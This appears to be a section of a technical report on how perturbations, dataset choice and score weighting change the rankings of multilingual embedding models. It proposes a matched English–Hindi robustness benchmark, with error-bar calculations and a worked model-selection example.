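Rewriting the text can change many models' ranks but have little effect on the final choice of model. On multilingual data, F2LLM-v2-4B has the highest average score before and after rewriting, while Harrier-270M falls from seventh place to last. On English data, NV-Embed-v2 drops from first to fourth and F2LLM-v2-4B moves into first. A team that chose by the original English scores would pick NV-Embed-v2, which scores less than 2 points below F2LLM-v2-4B on the rewritten text.

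### How datasets and weights change the ranking

Model rankings can also change without any change to the texts. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues tested how rankings on MTEB's multilingual leaderboard depend on the way scores are combined and the choice of datasets. They included only models not known to have been trained on the benchmark's datasets for the task in question. They combined the scores in 15 ways, pairing each of five ranking methods with each of three ways of weighting the datasets. They also grouped datasets with highly correlated scores and, three times, drew one at random from each group.

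The nine English clustering datasets form only four groups, and the four French ones form two, so much of the apparent evidence is repetition. Some models still ranked at or near the top no matter how the researchers combined the scores. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so for classification in all five languages they examined in detail (English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish), and bge-m3 did so for matching translations.

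In their Slavic study, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Where there were enough datasets to test, W averaged 0.986 across the 15 ways of combining scores. When they changed the selection of datasets, W was 0.976, but they could test this only for matching translations, in seven languages. They conclude that the main problem is a shortage of datasets rather than unstable rankings.

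That conclusion applies within one language and one task. Each of the 15 methods combines datasets in the same language, so a high W does not show that a multilingual ranking would stay the same if the languages were weighted differently.

Ponwitayarat and colleagues give each of SEA-BED's ten languages equal weight in their average, although Indonesian has 70 datasets and Tetum, a language of East Timor, has four. The table adds a second average that weights each language by its number of datasets.

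| Model | Indonesian | Lao | Tetum | Average, languages equal | Average, weighted by datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 79.9 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 75.8 | 77.6 |

The second model has 9 billion parameters, 16 times as many as the first. It does better than the first in Indonesian but trails it by more than 16 points in Lao. Lao counts for only 10% of the first average and 6% of the second, so both averages hide most of that weakness and would be of little use to a team in Laos.

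The choice of languages and tasks can reverse a ranking in the same way. Google's Gemini Embedding 001 is 1.1 points ahead of Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct on the nine-language version of AfriMTEB but 0.7 points behind on the full version. Uemura and colleagues changed the datasets as well as the languages between the two versions, so the reversal is not due to language alone.

Apparent differences between languages can come largely from the choice of datasets. In the Slavic study, LaBSE-en-ru is usually the most consistent model at matching translations in languages with several distinct datasets, while Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct is usually the most consistent in languages whose datasets are redundant. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the datasets rather than the languages.

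Retrieval shows a similar split. LaBSE-ru-turbo comes first in all six languages with one dataset, including Croatian and Polish, but in none of the four languages with two datasets. Bilingual-embedding-large leads in three of those four, and jina-embeddings-v3 leads in Russian. Croatian and Serbian are very similar, so if different models come first for them, the tests are a more likely cause than the languages. A second Croatian dataset could easily change the choice of model.

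## How to design a robustness benchmark for multilingual systems

To show whether English tests overstate or understate a model's sensitivity in Hindi, a benchmark has to compare the two languages on the same items with equally strong perturbations. HTEB's comparison of English and German comes closest to this, but models already handle German well, and Gemma generated the German sentences. Most of the components needed for a better test already exist.

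### A matched comparison

The design has four steps:

1. Collect items that exist in both languages and have the same correct answer, such as queries that should find the same document.
2. Perturb each item several times in each language.
3. Have speakers of each language judge whether the correct answer still holds and how much the text has changed. Discard the versions that fail, then choose among the rest so that the amount of change is about equal in the two languages.
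4. Run the same embedding models, with the same settings, on the original and the perturbed items.

If none of an item's Hausa versions pass, testers should remove the item from the English set too, so that the sets still match. They should report how many items they removed, because the remaining sentences may be simpler.

It would take less work to match perturbation strength across languages by choosing perturbed texts that move the embedding vectors equally far, but this fails if the vectors come from a model under test. If a model is more sensitive in Hindi, equally strong perturbations move its vectors further there, so matching on movement would remove the difference the test is supposed to measure.

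As a safeguard, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs its comparison once in a case with no true effect, which would also work here. Testers could perturb the English items twice with different random seeds and treat the second set as another language. If the estimated gap between the two sets is far from zero, the procedure is flawed.

### The estimate and its uncertainty

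For item $i$ in language $l$, let $s_{i,l}$ be the score on the original text and $s_{i,l,r}$ the score on the version from run $r$. With $R$ runs, the drop for that item is

$$d_{i,l} = s_{i,l} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} s_{i,l,r}$$

The estimate is the English drop minus the other language's drop, averaged over the $n$ items:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(d_{i,\text{English}} - d_{i,l}\right)$$

A positive $G$ means overstatement and a negative one understatement. Take an invented search test with 400 queries in English and Hindi and three runs of paraphrasing:

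| Language | Original | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 6.2 |
| Hindi | 74.0 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 8.6 |

Here $G$ is 6.2 − 8.6 = −2.4, so the English test seems to understate the Hindi drop by 2.4 points. Other queries or other paraphrases would have given a different figure. Suppose that the true gap varies between queries with a standard deviation of 24 points, and that the gap for a single query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of $G$ is then

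$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{24^2 + 30^2/3}{400}} = 1.48$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.3 to 0.5, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. It includes zero, so we cannot tell from this result whether English-only tests overstate or understate sensitivity. The table shows what would help settle this, assuming the estimate stays at −2.4.

| Test | Standard error | 95% interval |
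|---|---|---|
| 400 parallel queries, 3 runs | 1.48 | −5.3 to 0.5 |
| 400 parallel queries, 12 runs | 1.28 | −4.9 to 0.1 |
| 1,600 parallel queries, 3 runs | 0.74 | −3.9 to −0.9 |
| 400 unrelated queries in each language, 3 runs | 1.95 | −6.2 to 1.4 |

Quadrupling the number of queries halves the standard error, while quadrupling the number of runs reduces it by only a seventh. Parallel queries give a narrower interval than unrelated ones if queries that are hard to paraphrase safely in English tend to be hard in Hindi too (the last row assumes a correlation of 0.43 between the English and Hindi drops). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of question-by-question difference for comparing two models.

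A common mistake is to treat three runs of 400 queries as 1,200 independent results. That would shrink the standard error to 1.11 and the interval to between −4.6 and −0.2, and testers would wrongly conclude that English understates sensitivity in Hindi. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, avoids this by resampling whole questions with all their repeats. The same method works for Spearman correlation, which has no score for a single item. Testers draw items at random with replacement, recompute $G$, and repeat this a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

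Queries about the same document are not independent either. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that adds a term for every pair of items in the same group. If each document had two of the 400 queries, and the gaps within each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 1.48 to 1.69.

To claim that the English figure is good enough for Hindi, testers should decide beforehand how large a gap between the two they would ignore, say 2 points either way, and check that the whole interval for the gap lies inside those limits. An interval that extends beyond them does not support the claim, even if it includes zero.

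### Translated items and items written in the language

Translation is the easiest way to get parallel items, but it could bias a robustness test. According to *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Artetxe and colleagues found in 2020 that translating the two sentences of an inference pair independently leaves them with fewer words in common. If models rely on shared words, a paraphrase would then have fewer of them to remove, and the drop in scores in the translated language would look too small. Translating both sentences of a pair together should reduce the problem.

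*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) linked translation errors to a loss of about 6 to 8 points in generative models' accuracy, but the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. In a robustness test, such errors can shrink the drop in score from clean to perturbed text.

Test items written originally in the target language avoid these traces of translation, but they also test different content. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) compared machine-translated exam questions with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 generative models. The translated and native tests ranked the models similarly where the native test covered similar school subjects (Kendall's tau of up to 0.89), but agreed much less when the native test covered facts about Sweden (0.51). The Swedish test also required free answers instead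 of multiple choice, so local content may not explain the whole difference.

Embedding models can also rank differently on translated and native text. In *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity*, Bhasha-Embed-v0 came sixth of 13 models on Marathi pairs translated from English but practically tied for first on native ones. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a search benchmark for African languages, models based on Qwen3 did better on parallel health texts, while models based on E5 did better on culture and news texts that are not parallel. These texts differ in both topic and origin, so we can't tell which matters. Translation also tends to miss dialect and informal language. *VN-MTEB* (2025) acknowledges this limitation for its 41 datasets translated from English into Vietnamese.

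Testers can measure the effect of translation instead of guessing at it. They would have people write half of the items in English and half in Hindi, then translate each half into the other language. Let $a$ be the gap they want to know, and let $t$ be the amount by which translating a text shrinks its drop. Then

$$G_{\text{written in English}} = a + t, \qquad G_{\text{written in Hindi}} = a - t$$

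If the gap is 3 points in the first half and −1 in the second, the average of the two is $a = 1$ and half their difference is $t = 2$. A test made only of translations from English would have shown an overstatement of 3 points instead of the true 1. HTEB's German test consists only of such translations, so translation could account for its whole 1.6-point gap. The calculation assumes that translation has the same effect in both directions and that the two halves are about equally difficult. To keep the difficulty similar, the writers of both halves should work from the same list of topics.

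### Rules or a rewriting model

Rules suit a comparison between languages because testers can set the amount of noise exactly. A single typo rate means different things in Turkish and in English, so testers can introduce typos at several rates, such as 5%, 10% and 20% of words, and compare the resulting curves. However, rules cover only a small part of what users do, such as swapping two letters, and can't turn a polite question into three keywords.

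A language model can write the perturbed texts, but with less control over the changes. A benchmark should use at least two rewriting models, since Gemma's and Qwen3-8B's rewrites of the same English texts led to quite different drops in performance. It should also include some paraphrases written by people. Frank and Afli point out that embedding models trained on machine-written text may have learned the style of machine-written perturbations and so look more robust than they are.

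Repeated runs help only if the rewriting model produces different text each time. Frank and Afli ran HTEB's rewriting models at a temperature of zero, where a language model always picks the most likely next word. The random seed still changes the target language of a translation, but the paraphrases from different runs are probably almost identical. The small differences between HTEB runs may therefore understate how much scores depend on the particular paraphrase.

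### Many languages or many items

A budget for 8,000 parallel items could cover 40 languages with 200 items each or eight languages with 1,000 each. With the variation assumed in the English–Hindi example, the interval around each language's gap would be about ±4.1 points with 200 items and ±1.8 with 1,000. The 40-language benchmark would miss most gaps of the size that HTEB found between English and German.

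If none of the 40 languages really differed from English, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about two false alarms. Holm's correction, which Frank and Afli apply in HTEB, deals with this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, but that makes real gaps even harder to find. Testers would need about 1,700 parallel items for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap in a single language.

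A benchmark meant to measure what English-only tests overstate and understate should start with a few languages and many items in each. The languages should differ in script, word structure and amount of training text. English, German, Hindi, Turkish and Hausa would be more informative than English and four other European languages. A second part could cover many languages with fewer items each to find severe failures. For example, 200 items per language would clearly show a drop of 20 points.

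### What to report

Few benchmarks report how uncertain their results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language technology and machine learning, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A report on robustness across languages should give at least:

- the original score, the drop and the relative drop for each language and each perturbation, with intervals;
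- the average over languages, with its weights, and the result for the worst language;
- the results for translated queries and texts, separately from everything else;
- the amount of change in each language, the share of versions that speakers rejected and the name of the rewriting model.

The original scores let readers check for floor effects and calculate the relative drop. Translation needs its own column because it dominates HTEB's English total. Frank and Afli advise teams with only English users to leave translation out or report it separately. Results on native and translated items also belong in separate columns. Ponwitayarat and colleagues similarly separate human-made from machine-generated datasets in SEA-BED.

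When many languages are tested, the worst result is partly due to chance because each result is uncertain. If 40 languages were all equally sensitive and had 200 items each, the worst would still appear more than 4 points worse than the average. Testers should repeat the test on new items in the language with the worst result before they draw conclusions about it.

### One wording is only a sample

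Many recent embedding models take a short instruction along with the text, such as an instruction to find questions with the same meaning. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, used language models to help write about 40 suitable instructions for each of 11 English datasets, and tested them on six embedding models. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 2% to 6% of their average, and 30% to 45% in a few extreme cases. For a model with an average score of 70, a standard deviation of 4% is 2.8 points, which is more than the gap between HTEB's English and multilingual drops without translation.

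The choice of instruction can also change rankings. bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instructions and the other models kept their defaults. Most of the models' published scores were above the median of the scores Kostiuk and Enevoldsen obtained. The largest model tested had 0.6 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

HTEB keeps the instruction fixed, so it does not show how the choice of instruction affects the drop in scores on perturbed text. That choice could plausibly exaggerate the English drop. If developers choose the instruction that works best on the original English test, part of the original score comes from a chance match between the instruction and the test's wording, and paraphrasing the test may remove that advantage. A multilingual benchmark should use several instructions, apply the same ones to original and perturbed text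 in every language, and report how much the results vary between instructions. It could also check whether models do better on Hindi text with an instruction in Hindi or in English.

The wording of the test items is also a sample, since other users would have asked the same question differently. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating generative models over the whole range of rewordings that keep the meaning, and offer a way to estimate how many are enough. In *The Benchmark Is Not the Construct* (2026), which builds on HTEB, Frank and Afli develop a protocol for distribution-based evaluation of language technology.

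An invented example shows why the distribution matters and not only its average. Two search models each find the right document in 80% of searches:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Succeeds with 8 of 10 wordings of every query | Succeeds with every wording of 80% of queries and no wording of the rest |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Queries that succeed with at least one wording | 100% | 80% |
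| Queries that succeed with every wording | 0% | 80% |

If a search with model C fails, the user can rephrase it and will probably succeed, but with model D, rephrasing never helps. A benchmark that reports only the average drop doesn't show this difference, although the two models need different remedies. A system built on C could search with several rewordings at once, while D needs training on the kinds of query it always fails.

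### Cost and a minimal set of tests

Running each of HTEB's eight rewritings three times produces 24 new versions of each text. Backtranslation and summarised expansion each take two steps, so each text requires 30 calls to the rewriting model. For 900 queries in each of three languages, that is 81,000 calls, or about six hours at the 0.27 seconds per text that Gemma took for PTEB's English paraphrases. Expansion would take longer because it generates about four times as much text.

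Frank and Afli do not expect every team to run the full set. They recommend choosing by use:

| Use | Rewritings to test |
|---|---|
| Every application | Paraphrasing, plus either Expansion or Summarisation, whichever is closer to what users do |
| Input in several languages | Add Translation |
| Comparison of texts in different languages | Add Cross-Translation |

Translating English queries into languages such as French or Arabic is mainly a substitute for missing data. A team that has a parallel test in the languages it serves learns more from that test.

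Checking the rewritings is also affordable. For HTEB, Frank and Afli estimated that a person needs about 30 seconds to rate one rewriting, and they paid at least $24 an hour. At that rate, three ratings each for 100 texts cost $60 per language and perturbation. Finding good raters may be harder than paying them. Some of HTEB's online workers appeared to use AI for their answers after confirming that they would not, so Frank and Afli turned where possible to people whose work they could assess in other ways. Reliable raters matter most for a language like Hausa, where a rater who relies on a language model could miss the errors that such models make.

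### A team with only English results

Suppose a company offers search over help articles in English, Hindi and Hausa, and its users search in their own language. The company has robustness results for two embedding models, but only in English. Model A scores 88 and drops by 4 points under perturbation, while model B scores 84 and drops by 5. The company would choose A based on these figures.

The English results are weak evidence about Hindi and Hausa. Typos hurt generative models somewhat more in Hindi than in English, but HTEB has no search data in Hindi or Hausa and does not translate queries into either. Adding a guessed margin to the drop in English scores would not help much, because the Hindi and Hausa scores on unperturbed text are unknown too.

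The team can build a first matched test from Belebele, a reading test with the same 900 questions in each of 122 language variants, including English, Hindi and Hausa. *MIMO* (2026) describes how to use it for search, with each question as the query and the passage that answers it as the document to find. Belebele has few passages, so the team should add other texts in each language to make the search harder. Its texts are translations from English, so the team should also collect a few hundred real queries in each language from its own users and check whether the same model performs best on them.

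The team would start with paraphrasing and summarisation, since people often shorten a question to a few keywords when they search. Three runs of each in all three languages would take 16,200 calls, or a little over an hour at PTEB's speed. The team would then add typos and two changes that an English test can't include. The first is writing Hindi in Latin letters, for which Belebele has a version. The second is replacing the Hausa letters ɓ, ɗ and ƙ with plain b, d and k, as people often do when typing, which a simple rule can imitate. Speakers would check 100 examples of each kind of rewriting in each language, and more in Hausa, where Gemma's paraphrases sometimes fail completely.

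Suppose the test gives these results, averaged over the perturbations:

| Language | Model A, original | Model A, perturbed | Model B, original | Model B, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 84 | 84 | 79 |
| Hindi | 80 | 74 | 79 | 74 |
| Hausa | 52 | 43 | 66 | 59 |

The English result understates model A's drop by 2 points in Hindi and 5 in Hausa. For model B, it matches the drop in Hindi and understates the drop in Hausa by 2 points. With 900 queries and the same variation as in the earlier example, each gap is uncertain by about 2 points either way, and slightly more because some questions share a passage, so only the 5-point gap is clear.

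The perturbed scores matter more for choosing a model than the gaps do. If 60% of searches are in English, 30% in Hindi and 10% in Hausa, model A averages 76.9 and model B 75.5, so A still has the higher average. But if these scores were the percentage of searches that succeed, A would fail on more than half of Hausa speakers' searches. A team that requires a score of at least 55 in every language has to reject A. Because users search only in their own language, the company could also keep separate collections and use A for English and B for Hausa. The two models tie in Hindi after perturbation, so the company could choose between them there on speed or price.
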